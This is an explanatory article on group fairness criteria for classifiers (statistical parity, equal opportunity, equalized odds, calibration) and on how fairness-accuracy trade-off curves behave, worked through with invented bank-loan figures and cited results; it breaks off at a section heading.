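# Fairness criteria that use the true outcome, criteria that ignore it, and the shape of fairness-accuracy trade-off curves

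## What do these fairness criteria measure, and which of them use the true outcome?

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions on the decisions that a predictive system makes about people. Each one requires a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnic origins. Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for measuring fairness, lists statistical parity (also called demographic parity), equal opportunity and equalized odds as the most common. Statistical parity compares how often each group receives a favourable decision. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare that rate among people with the same true outcome, such as applicants who would repay a loan. Making a system fairer can make it less accurate, and the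 size of the loss depends heavily on whether the criterion uses true outcomes.

### A classifier and its errors

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns a prediction. Here the prediction is always yes or no, and it is also the decision, so a bank that predicts repayment approves the loan. Many classifiers first compute a score, an estimate of the probability that the person's outcome is positive, and then return yes for everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

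The true outcome is what the classifier is meant to predict, here whether the applicant would repay. The data contain only the recorded outcome, which can differ from the true one. For example, *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how sick the patient was, although Black patients in the United States tend to spend less on care because they face more barriers to it. The examples below assume that the recorded outcome is correct.

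"Positive" will mean repayment. Work on loan default often labels default as positive instead, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative, as *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan (2023), points out.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups (the numbers are invented):

| | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default | Group 2, would repay | Group 2, would default |
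|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 64 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Refused | 16 | 14 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose outcome is positive, which is 80% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2. The selection rate is the share that receives a positive prediction, which is 70% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. The true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the bank approves, which is 64 of 80 (80%) in Group 1 and 35 of 50 (70%) in Group 2. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that the bank approves, which is 6 of 20 (30%) in Group 1 and 5 of 50 (10%) in Group 2. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the outcome, which is 158 of 200 (79%) for the bank.

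### The three criteria and their gaps

Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the outcome and G for the group, with 1 standing for yes or positive. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. For the bank it is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the other two criteria. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

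P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

Under equal opportunity, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The criterion doesn't restrict approval rates for people who would default. The equal opportunity gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people with a negative outcome, so that false positive rates must be equal as well:

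P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 2)

Any classifier that meets equalized odds therefore also meets equal opportunity. Equalized odds involves two differences, which can be combined into a single number in more than one way. Fairlearn takes the larger, which for the bank is the difference in false positive rates, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Some authors add the two differences instead.

A fairness criterion can compare groups' rates by their ratio instead of their difference. The bank's selection rates of 0.40 and 0.70 have a ratio of 0.57, below the 0.80 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" that US employment law uses as a first sign of discrimination. Fairlearn cautions against using that threshold in other settings, and notes that even in employment law a ratio below it is not conclusive evidence of discrimination.

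### Shuffling the outcomes

If we randomly shuffle the applicants' outcomes within each group, the predictions and each group's base rate stay the same, but repayment is no longer related to approval. The bank approved 70% of applicants in Group 1, so on average it will have approved 70% of that group's repayers and 70% of its defaulters. In Group 2, both figures are 40%.

| | Group 1 before | Group 2 before | Difference before | Group 1 after | Group 2 after | Difference after |
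|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The parity gap is unchanged, but the equal opportunity gap has tripled, the equalized odds gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.30, and accuracy has dropped from 79% to 56%. An auditor who saw only the selection rates could not distinguish the careful bank from the one that, in effect, chose at random.

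All three criteria are computed from predictions, so the summary people sometimes give, "parity is about predictions, equalized odds is about outcomes", is misleading. The criteria differ in whether the calculation also matches each prediction with the same person's outcome. Comparing outcomes alone would only compare base rates, which don't measure anything about the classifier. All three criteria are "oblivious" in Hardt and colleagues' sense, meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of group, prediction and outcome, and never on the features used to make the prediction. Statistical parity needs only the group and the prediction.

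An employer can compute its parity gap on the day it sends out offers, but it has to wait for outcomes to compute a true positive rate, and it may never learn the outcomes for applicants it turned down. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 4,000 people in China, France, Japan and the United States about fairness criteria, give this as a reason why criteria that leave accuracy aside are often useful in practice.

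Part of the confusion may come from the algebra. Every approved applicant would either repay or default, so within any group

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, write the parity gap in a form equivalent to this one. Parity does not depend on outcomes, even though the formula contains base rates and true positive rates, because the outcomes cancel. In Group 1 the sum is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 before the shuffle and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.70 after it.

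The same identity shows that equalized odds can hold without statistical parity, so Fairlearn is mistaken to describe equalized odds as stricter, as though it were parity with further conditions. If the bank had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, equalized odds would hold exactly, but the selection rates would be 68% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2. Google's teaching page *Fairness* gives a similar example for equal opportunity, in which a college admits 40% of qualified students in both the majority and the minority, but 17.5% of all majority students and 30% of all minority students.

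Parity does not imply equalized odds either. The chapter *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires at the same rate in two groups, but diligently in one and carelessly in the other. Similarly, the bank could approve 50 sure repayers in Group 1 and 50 randomly chosen applicants in Group 2. Its parity gap would be zero, but its false positive rate would be 0% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2. Conversely, a perfect predictor meets equalized odds but fails parity whenever the groups' base rates differ.

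### Where quotas fit

The word "quota" covers several rules. One fixes the same selection rate for every group, which is statistical parity. Another fixes the same number of places for every group, which matches statistical parity only when the groups are equally large. Neither rule uses the true outcome. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) gives a job-interview example in which inviting two women and two men satisfies equal numbers, while proportional equality would require inviting five women and one man. Sasaki and colleagues call the equal-numbers rule "quantitative parity" and included it in their survey because it is closely linked to affirmative action.

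A quota can also be proportional to the number of qualified people in each group, which uses outcomes only as group totals. In the example, 80 people in Group 1 and 50 in Group 2 would repay, so a bank with 104 loans to give would reserve 64 for Group 1 and 40 for Group 2. Any members of each group can receive them. If the bank holds a lottery within each group, it meets the quota exactly, with true and false positive rates of 64% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2, and all three gaps are 0.24. Equal opportunity differs from this quota only because it counts just the loans that go to people who would repay, so the bank has to find out whether each approval was right.

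Philosophers have studied a version of this quota for scores. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, discuss Ratio Base Rate Tracking, which requires the ratio of average score to base rate to be the same for every group. If the only scores are 0 and 1, the average score is the selection rate and the condition is the proportional quota. They give an example with two groups of three people. Two people in the first group have the relevant property, and everyone in that group scores 2/3. One person in the second group has it, and everyone there scores 1/3. Each group's average score equals its base rate, but people without the property average 2/3 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, so equalized odds fails.

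Stewart and colleagues also state that the ratio condition and equalized odds can both hold only if the scores are perfect or the base rates are equal. This seems slightly too strong. A bank that approved half of the repayers in each group (40 and 25) and no defaulters would meet both conditions, even though the base rates differ and the bank wrongly refused many repayers.

"Equalized quotas" is not a standard name for any of these rules.

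### What a trade-off curve plots

A trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows how much accuracy is lost in closing a gap. The horizontal axis gives the largest gap permitted, and the vertical axis gives the highest accuracy that any available classifier can reach within that limit. Chai and colleagues compute their curves by capping the gap, solving for the best accuracy, and repeating this for evenly spaced caps between 0 and 1.

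The bank's parity curve is simple enough to work out by hand. Assume that the bank cannot improve its predictions but may adjust them, using only the applicant's group and, where needed, a lottery. (Hardt and colleagues call the result a "derived" predictor.)

With no limit on the parity gap, the bank maximizes accuracy by approving everyone in Group 1, since 16 of the 30 people it had refused there would repay, and leaving its Group 2 decisions unchanged. Accuracy is then 80% and the gap is 0.60. If the largest permitted gap is 0.30, the original predictions are the most accurate option, at 79%. To bring the gap to zero, the bank keeps the most accuracy by approving 30 of the 60 refused applicants in Group 2 by lottery. Only a quarter of them would repay, so the bank makes 15 fewer correct predictions than it did originally, and accuracy falls to 71.5%. Turning away 30 approved applicants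 in Group 1 would lower accuracy more, because nearly all of them would repay. Straight lines join the three points. Reducing the gap from 0.60 to 0.30 lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and reducing it from 0.30 to zero lowers accuracy by another 7.5.

On a falling curve, accuracy drops as the permitted gap shrinks, and the slope at any point measures how much accuracy is lost with the next small reduction. On a flat curve, the gap can shrink to zero without any loss of accuracy. No such curve can rise as the permitted gap shrinks, because every classifier that satisfies a limit of 0.05 also satisfies a limit of 0.10.

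Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, define the frontier by dominance instead. A decision rule is on the frontier if no other rule is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one of them. Under this definition, a completely flat curve shrinks to the single point at its left end, where accuracy is highest and the gap is zero.

Published plots use different axes. Wilms and Heitz put the gap on the vertical axis and the decision maker's benefit, rather than accuracy, on the horizontal axis, so the best rules lie at the lower right. For instance, a good approval counts as 1, a bad one as -0.5 and a refusal as 0. Accuracy treats wrongly refusing an applicant and wrongly approving one as equally bad, which few lenders would accept.

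The curve also depends on which classifiers are allowed. The bank's curve covers only adjustments to predictions the bank already has, Chai and colleagues consider one type of neural network at a time, and Wilms and Heitz allow every possible rule based on a given set of features. Allowing more rules can raise the curve but never lower it. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) add in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that finding the exact frontier requires full knowledge of the population, so a curve drawn from a sample is an estimate.

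In Chai and colleagues' experiments, the parity curves fall noticeably while the equalized odds curves are almost flat. The researchers call the flatness counter-intuitive and say it arises because equalized odds measures disparities "by error rates, instead of the predictions alone".

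## Why does accuracy close the equalized odds gap but not the parity gap?

A perfect predictor illustrates Chai and colleagues' explanation for their flat curves. Equalized odds compares error rates, and a perfect predictor makes no errors. If a bank could foresee who would repay, it would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so its equalized odds gap would be zero however much the groups differed. But its selection rate in each group would equal that group's base rate. With the earlier example's base rates of 80% and 50%, the parity gap would be 30 percentage points. To meet parity, the bank would have to reject some applicants it knew would repay or approve some it knew would not.

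Hardt and colleagues used this argument against parity. They argued that the perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it represents what actually happens, and that a criterion that excludes it can cause large losses. Equalized odds and equal opportunity always allow it. Hardt and colleagues added that their criterion gets easier to meet as the predictor gets more accurate, which gives decision makers a reason to improve it. Under equalized odds, a bank that predicts badly for one group bears the resulting loss itself and can reduce it by collecting better data. Under parity, even perfect data would leave a loss as long as base rates differed.

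No bank has a perfect predictor, though, so it also matters how the two gaps behave on the way there.

### Splitting the parity gap into three parts

Write p for a group's base rate, t for its true positive rate and f for its false positive rate. In these symbols, the earlier formula for a group's selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f, and the parity gap is the difference between two such sums. A difference between two products splits into two parts:

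p₁t₁ − p₂t₂ = p̄ × (t₁ − t₂) + t̄ × (p₁ − p₂)

The bar marks the simple average of the two groups' values. Splitting the false positive part in the same way and collecting terms gives

parity gap = p̄ × (t₁ − t₂) + (1 − p̄) × (f₁ − f₂) + (p₁ − p₂) × (t̄ − f̄)

This version keeps the sign, so a negative gap means the second group has the higher selection rate. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) proves a version that takes one group as the reference. Averaging the results for the two reference groups gives the formula above.

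The first two terms come from differences in how the classifier treats people with the same outcome, and equalized odds sets both to zero. The third is the difference in base rates multiplied by t̄ − f̄, which measures how much more often the classifier approves people who would repay than people who would default. This quantity, the classifier's skill, is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect predictor.

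Suppose that two equally large groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, and that the classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both:

| True / false positive rate | Accuracy | Selection rate, first group | Selection rate, second group | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 80% | 56% | 44% | 0 | 12 points |
| 90% / 10% | 90% | 58% | 42% | 0 | 16 points |
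| 100% / 0% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 20 points |

Here the parity gap is 20 points times the skill. Each improvement in skill moves the selection rates closer to the groups' base rates, and therefore further from each other.

When error rates differ between groups, the parity gap can also shrink as accuracy rises. The table below splits the gap for the bank from the previous section, whose groups have base rates of 80% and 50%. All terms are in percentage points.

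| Bank's decisions | Accuracy | True positive term | False positive term | Base rate term | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 6.5 | 7 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Outcomes shuffled within groups | 56% | 19.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Most accurate adjustment | 80% | 19.5 | 31.5 | 9 | 60 |
| Adjusted to meet parity | 71.5% | −3.25 | −8.75 | 12 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

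The original bank, the shuffled one and the perfect predictor all have a parity gap of 30 points. The shuffled bank's gap comes entirely from treating people with the same outcome differently, while the perfect predictor's comes entirely from the difference in base rates. The most accurate adjustment approves everyone in Group 1 and has a gap of 60 points, so greater accuracy doesn't always widen the parity gap. As a classifier approaches perfect accuracy, its equalized odds gap approaches zero, while its parity gap rises or falls toward the difference in base rates.

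In the row that meets parity, the bank has some skill and the base rate term is positive, so the other two terms have to be negative. This means the bank must favour Group 2 among people with the same outcome. The terms can also cancel when base rates are equal. In an extreme case from Rivas and Frank, half of each group has a positive outcome, and the classifier is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. It selects half of each group, so the parity gap is zero, but the equal opportunity gap is 100 points.

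Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, had already proved that a classifier that meets equalized odds cannot have a larger parity gap than the perfect predictor. This follows from the decomposition, because only the base rate term remains and skill cannot exceed 1. Their claim that their training method achieves equalized odds "without impacting demographic parity" goes further than the theorem, which compares the new classifier with the perfect predictor, not with the classifier it replaces. A bank that replaced a classifier that met parity with the 90/10 one in the first table would open a parity gap of 16 points.

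### Why the two criteria exclude each other

If equalized odds holds, the parity gap is the difference in base rates times the classifier's skill. For parity to hold as well, one of the two factors must be zero. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the classifier approves people who would default as often as people who would repay, which is no better than chance.

Two papers from 2026 prove this. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate it with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of its 2,000 young workers would. They compare four ways of running the preselection (each cell gives the figure for experienced workers, then for young workers):

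| Operating point | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Only A meets both parity and equalized odds, and it amounts to a lottery. B meets equalized odds but not parity. C meets parity and equal opportunity, even though the base rates differ and the classifier is well above chance. Parity therefore conflicts with equalized odds as a whole, and a bank can combine it with equal opportunity if it accepts unequal false positive rates. Among workers who would not repay on time, C preselects 26% of the young and 10% of the experienced.

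Bargh and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. When a group's true positive rate is plotted against its false positive rate, the combinations that produce a selection rate of q lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p, where p is the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which can cross only once. They cross where the true and false positive rates both equal q, because a lottery that approves a share q of everyone produces that selection rate whatever the base rate is. Any other way of meeting parity puts the two groups at different points and so violates equalized odds.

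Chai and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, the best classifier that meets both equalized odds and parity is no more accurate than approving everyone or refusing everyone. In the mortgage example, the lottery at point A classifies 59% of applicants correctly, while refusing everyone meets both criteria and classifies 72.5% correctly. For the bank in the previous section, the best option is to approve everyone, which is 65% accurate, compared with the 71.5% it could reach under parity alone.

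There were proofs before the 2026 ones. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called the incompatibility well known, and Bargh and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Garg, Villasenor and Foggo with the same condition on base rates.

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and a decision maker might be satisfied with two small gaps. The decomposition limits this too. The weights p̄ and 1 − p̄ add up to one, so the first two terms together cannot be larger than the equalized odds gap. It follows that

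parity gap + equalized odds gap ≥ difference in base rates × skill

With base rates of 60% and 40%, the two gaps must add up to at least 16 points when skill is 0.8 and at least 4 points when it is 0.2. This fits what Chai and colleagues found when they computed the smallest combinations of the two gaps at several levels of accuracy. The conflict was clear whenever they required more accuracy than a constant prediction achieves, and it weakened as they relaxed that requirement.

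The result matters for audits that check only parity. Bargh and colleagues note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for a form of parity when organizations use profiling to select people for closer investigation. They recommend that auditors look for differences in base rates before relying on a parity result, since parity and equalized odds can each hold without the other.

### An accounting identity for calibrated scores

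Many banks use scores, for which calibration is another popular criterion. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay. A score can be calibrated for the population as a whole but not within groups. Suppose equally many people from each of two groups score 0.7. If 80% of them repay in one group and 60% in the other, the overall rate is still 70%, but the same score corresponds to a different repayment rate in each group.

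Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole ("globally calibrated") and then measure two kinds of unfairness:

- Error imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. It is zero if the scores meet equalized odds.
- Miscalibration within groups is the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score.

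They compute the first difference for each outcome and the second for each score, and then add them up with weights. The weight is the share of the population with that outcome or score, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the first group's share of those people. A difference therefore counts most where there are many people and both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

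error imbalance + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × (first group's share of positive outcomes − first group's share of negative outcomes)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each person's score and their outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof uses covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. Let Y be the outcome, Z the score, and G a variable that is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Let D be the difference between the two shares in the identity.

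1. The covariance of Y and G equals the miscalibration term plus the covariance of Z and G. This step needs global calibration, which lets the score stand in for the average outcome at each score.
2. The covariance of Z and G equals the error imbalance term plus a remainder, which arises because people with positive outcomes have higher scores and a different mix of groups. The remainder is the variance of Z times D.
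3. The covariance of Y and G is the variance of Y times D. The two unfairness terms therefore add up to (variance of Y − variance of Z) × D, and for a calibrated score the difference between the variances is exactly the mean squared error.

In the 60/40 example, the 80/20 classifier gives approved applicants a score of 0.8 and refused applicants a score of 0.2, matching the share of each who repay. Its mean squared error is 0.16. The first group makes up 60% of the people who repay and 40% of those who default, a difference of 0.2, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. Error imbalance is zero because equalized odds holds, so the whole budget goes to miscalibration. All approved applicants have a score of 0.8, but 86% of those in the first group repay, compared with 73% in the second. The budget falls to 0.018 for the 90/10 classifier, where these repayment rates are 93% and 86%, and to zero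 for the perfect predictor.

A bank that knew only each applicant's group would have the reverse problem. It could score everyone in the first group 0.6 and everyone in the second 0.4. These scores are calibrated within each group, so the whole budget, now 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, is error imbalance.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that scores cannot be both calibrated within groups and balanced across them unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This follows from the identity, because the budget is zero only in those two cases. When base rates differ, equalized odds is therefore fully compatible with calibration only when prediction is perfect, and with parity only when accuracy is at chance level. The parity gap is not a term in the identity, and it grows from 12 to 20 points between the 80/20 classifier and the perfect one, while the budget falls from 0.032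 to zero.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS (reoffending by defendants in Broward County, Florida), Adult (incomes above $50,000 in US census data), German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained four types of model on each dataset, starting with one feature and adding more until they had used them all. They then recalibrated the scores and sorted them into 20 equal-sized bins. In all four datasets, the sum of the two unfairness terms closely tracked the predicted budget and fell as the added features made the models more accurate. This is reassuring about the estimates, but the test could hardly have failed with well-calibrated scores because the identity is a mathematical fact.

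In their second, more informative experiment, they applied nine settings of existing fairness methods, five from the Fairlearn library and four from a similar library, AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the model less accurate, which increased the total. The researchers then trained logistic regressions with a growing penalty on error imbalance, and the imbalance shrank while miscalibration and the total grew. Penalizing the imbalance only among people with positive outcomes also shrank the imbalance among people with negative outcomes in some datasets, but reversed its direction in COMPAS.

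### When better predictions open a gap

Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements holds for the budget, but not always for the equalized odds gap. Suppose the bank in the 60/40 example finds better data on the first group only, and its true and false positive rates there improve from 80/20 to 90/10. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the equalized odds gap grows from zero to 10 points.

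The budget nevertheless falls, from 0.032 to about 0.025, and the error imbalance term stays at zero. The identity is signed, so differences in opposite directions cancel. People in the first group who would repay are now 10 points more likely to get a loan than their counterparts in the second group, and people who would default are 10 points less likely. The two differences have equal weights here, so they sum to zero. Elzayn and Goldin explicitly say they don't consider such offsets ethically acceptable in themselves, and they suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest imbalance should target it directly.

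Hardt and colleagues want accuracy to be equally high in all groups, so they would count it as a strength of equalized odds that this bank violates it. But the example qualifies their claim that accuracy makes the criterion easier to meet. Unequal data are also not the only obstacle. *Classification* notes that when groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, even the best possible predictor generally has different error rates across groups.

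A classifier's errors can all fall on people with one outcome in one group, so its equalized odds gap can be as large as its overall error rate divided by that subgroup's share of the population. In the 60/40 example, the smallest such subgroup is 20% of the population, so the gap can reach 25 points at 95% accuracy and 5 points at 99%. This limit is much looser for small minorities. If a group is 5% of the population and 40% of its members would repay, those people are 2% of all applicants, and a bank could wrongly refuse half of them and still be 99% accurate.

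## How much accuracy must statistical parity cost?

When base rates differ, even a bank that could foresee every outcome would have to make errors to meet parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

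### A proof in two steps

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in a single group would repay and the bank approves 50 people. Even if everyone it approves would repay, it has refused 10 others who would too, so it has made at least 10 errors. If it instead approved 45 repayers and 5 defaulters, it also refused 15 repayers, for a total of 20 errors.

In general, wrong approvals push a group's selection rate above its base rate, and wrong refusals push it below. The distance between the two rates is the difference between the two kinds of error, while the error rate is their sum. With everything measured as a share of the group,

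|selection rate − base rate| = |wrong approvals − wrong refusals| ≤ wrong approvals + wrong refusals = error rate

The second step connects the groups. Write p₁ and p₂ for the base rates, with p₁ the larger, s₁ and s₂ for the selection rates, and e₁ and e₂ for the error rates. The difference in base rates splits into three parts:

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − p₂)

By the first step, the first part is at most e₁ and the last is at most e₂. The middle part is at most the permitted parity gap, g. Therefore

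e₁ + e₂ ≥ (p₁ − p₂) − g

Under exact parity, g is zero, and at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. If g is as large as the difference in base rates, the bound places no limit on the error rates.

Zhao and Gordon write the proof in terms of total variation distance, a general measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no variable, this is the difference between the two shares of yes, so the steps are the same. The proof doesn't depend on the algorithm or on the facts it uses, so the bound would apply equally to human loan officers.

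### The perfect predictor's straight line

In the 60/40 example, with 100 applicants in each group, a bank that knows who would repay starts with 100% accuracy and a parity gap of 20 points. Each one-point reduction in the gap requires one wrong decision among the 200 applicants, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

| Largest permitted gap | Best accuracy, limiting the parity gap | Best accuracy, limiting the equalized odds gap |
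|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100% | 100% |
| 15 points | 97.5% | 100% |
| 10 points | 95% | 100% |
| 5 points | 92.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 90% | 100% |

No classifier can be more accurate than the parity column shows at the same gap. By the bound, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 20 points minus the gap, and because the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is half that sum. The equalized odds column stays at 100% because the perfect predictor meets equalized odds.

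If a classifier meets equalized odds, its parity gap is the difference in base rates times its skill, so the lower bound shrinks to the difference in base rates times (1 − skill). Zhao and colleagues write that the bound vanishes for such classifiers, which is nearly right. The bound is zero only for a perfect predictor, but it never prevents a classifier from approaching perfect accuracy.

The bank can reach parity in several ways that are equally accurate but affect different people:

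| Change to the perfect predictions | Loans | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 20 defaulters in the second group | 120 | 90% | 0 | 33 points |
| Refuse 20 repayers in the first group | 80 | 90% | 33 points | 33 points |
| Make 10 changes of each kind | 100 | 90% | 17 points | 17 points |

All three fall at the same point on the trade-off curve, although the first gives out 40 more loans than the second and refuses nobody who would repay.

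### Groups of different sizes

When one group is smaller, each changed decision there moves the selection rate further, so the cheapest way to narrow the gap is to make all the errors in the smaller group. Narrowing the gap by 10 points takes errors for 10% of that group's members. As a share of the whole population,

accuracy lost = smaller group's share × reduction in the parity gap

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proved that no classifier can do better than this line. Zhao and Gordon describe their result as the first to quantify the trade-off for the groups' joint error, but Kamiran and Calders had given the exact answer for overall accuracy eight years earlier. The line also follows from Zhao and Gordon's bound, because overall error is the average of the group error rates weighted by group size, so it is at least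 the smaller group's share times the sum of those rates.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, restated the formula and explained whose decisions change. To reach parity when the favoured group is smaller, an otherwise perfect predictor rejects some of that group's members who deserve approval; when the disadvantaged group is smaller, it approves some of that group's members who don't deserve it.

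Parity for a small minority therefore reduces overall accuracy only slightly. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants and the base rates differ by 20 percentage points, parity reduces overall accuracy by one percentage point, but a fifth of the minority gets a wrong decision. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can be small while a minority's error is large, which is one reason to look at the sum of the group error rates, where both groups count equally.

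A lender with a fixed budget must refuse an applicant in one group for every extra approval in the other. Kamiran and Calders show that the loss in accuracy is then 2 × first group's share × second group's share × reduction in the gap. With equal groups, this is the same as the loss without a fixed budget, but with a 10% minority, the loss per point of reduction in the gap rises from 0.10 to 0.18 points.

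Both formulas assume that the decision maker may treat people differently by group. Kamiran and Calders rule this out for their own methods, partly because it could count as reverse discrimination. They treat the lines as upper limits that a classifier can at best approach if it does not use group membership.

A similar limit holds when the prediction is a number, such as income in dollars. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) replaces the difference in base rates with a distance between the two groups' distributions of outcomes. If the distributions are identical, the limit is zero and parity need not reduce accuracy.

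### The line for the Adult data

In Žliobaitė's sample of the Adult income data, 24.7% of people earned more than $50,000, and the rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. The formula also requires the groups' shares, which can be calculated from another of her results. She reports that the gap is 54.4% of the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate, so the largest possible gap is 19.9 / 0.544 = 36.6 points. The gap is largest when every positive prediction goes to a man, and it then equals the overall selection rate divided by men's share of the sample. Men's share is therefore 24.7 / 36.6, or 67.5%, which is close to the 67.3% that Zhao and Gordon give for their copy of the data.

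Women make up the remaining 32.5%, so parity would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by 0.325 × 19.9 = 6.5 points, to at most 93.5%. It would reach that figure by wrongly predicting high incomes for about a fifth of all women and making no errors about men. If the total number of positive predictions had to stay the same, the loss would be 8.7 points.

Real classifiers fall well short of this limit. Žliobaitė's logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was 84.9% accurate with no attempt at parity, so we can't tell from the 93.5% limit how much accuracy it would lose if it had to satisfy parity.

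### Where the bound is silent

The bank in the first section has the same problem. Its error rates were 22% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2, a total of 42 points, while the base rates differed by only 30 points. The bound therefore requires no further errors, yet reaching parity lowered the bank's accuracy from 79% to 71.5%.

Errors help with parity only if they bring the selection rates together. In each group, the bank wrongly refused 10 more people than it wrongly approved, so each group's selection rate was 10 points below its base rate and the gap between the groups remained 30 points. The bound does not distinguish these errors from ones that would have narrowed the gap.

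Parity may or may not reduce accuracy when the bound doesn't require any loss. Suppose a bank knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and the two groups are the same size, with base rates of 60% and 40%. Its most accurate policy is to approve everyone in the first group and refuse everyone in the second. That policy is 60% accurate, while every policy that meets parity is 50% accurate, so parity lowers accuracy by 10 points. In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, most applicants in both groups would not repay on time, so a bank that knew only each applicant's group would be most accurate if it refused everyone. That policy already meets parity, so requiring parity doesn't lower accuracy. The bound requires no loss in either example because the two groups' error rates already add up to more than the difference in base rates.

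Kamiran and Calders offer a rough estimate for imperfect classifiers. They assume that the decision maker narrows the gap by changing some predictions at random within each group, and that a changed prediction is as likely to have been right as any other. The expected loss is then

(2 × accuracy − 1) × smaller group's share × reduction in the gap

The first factor appears because changing a correct prediction creates an error, while changing a wrong one removes an error. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a classifier that is right half the time. Other things being equal, less accurate classifiers therefore lose less accuracy.

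The estimate can be too high or too low for a particular bank. For the bank in the first section, it gives 0.58 × 0.5 × 30 = 8.7 points, but the actual loss was 7.5 because the refusals that the bank reversed were right only 75% of the time. For the 80/20 classifier in the previous section, it gives 3.6 points for closing the 12-point gap, but the actual loss is 4.3 because the decisions that lose the least accuracy when changed are right 86% of the time. A bank with scores can often lose less accuracy than either figure by changing its least certain decisions first.

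### Hiding group membership from a neural network

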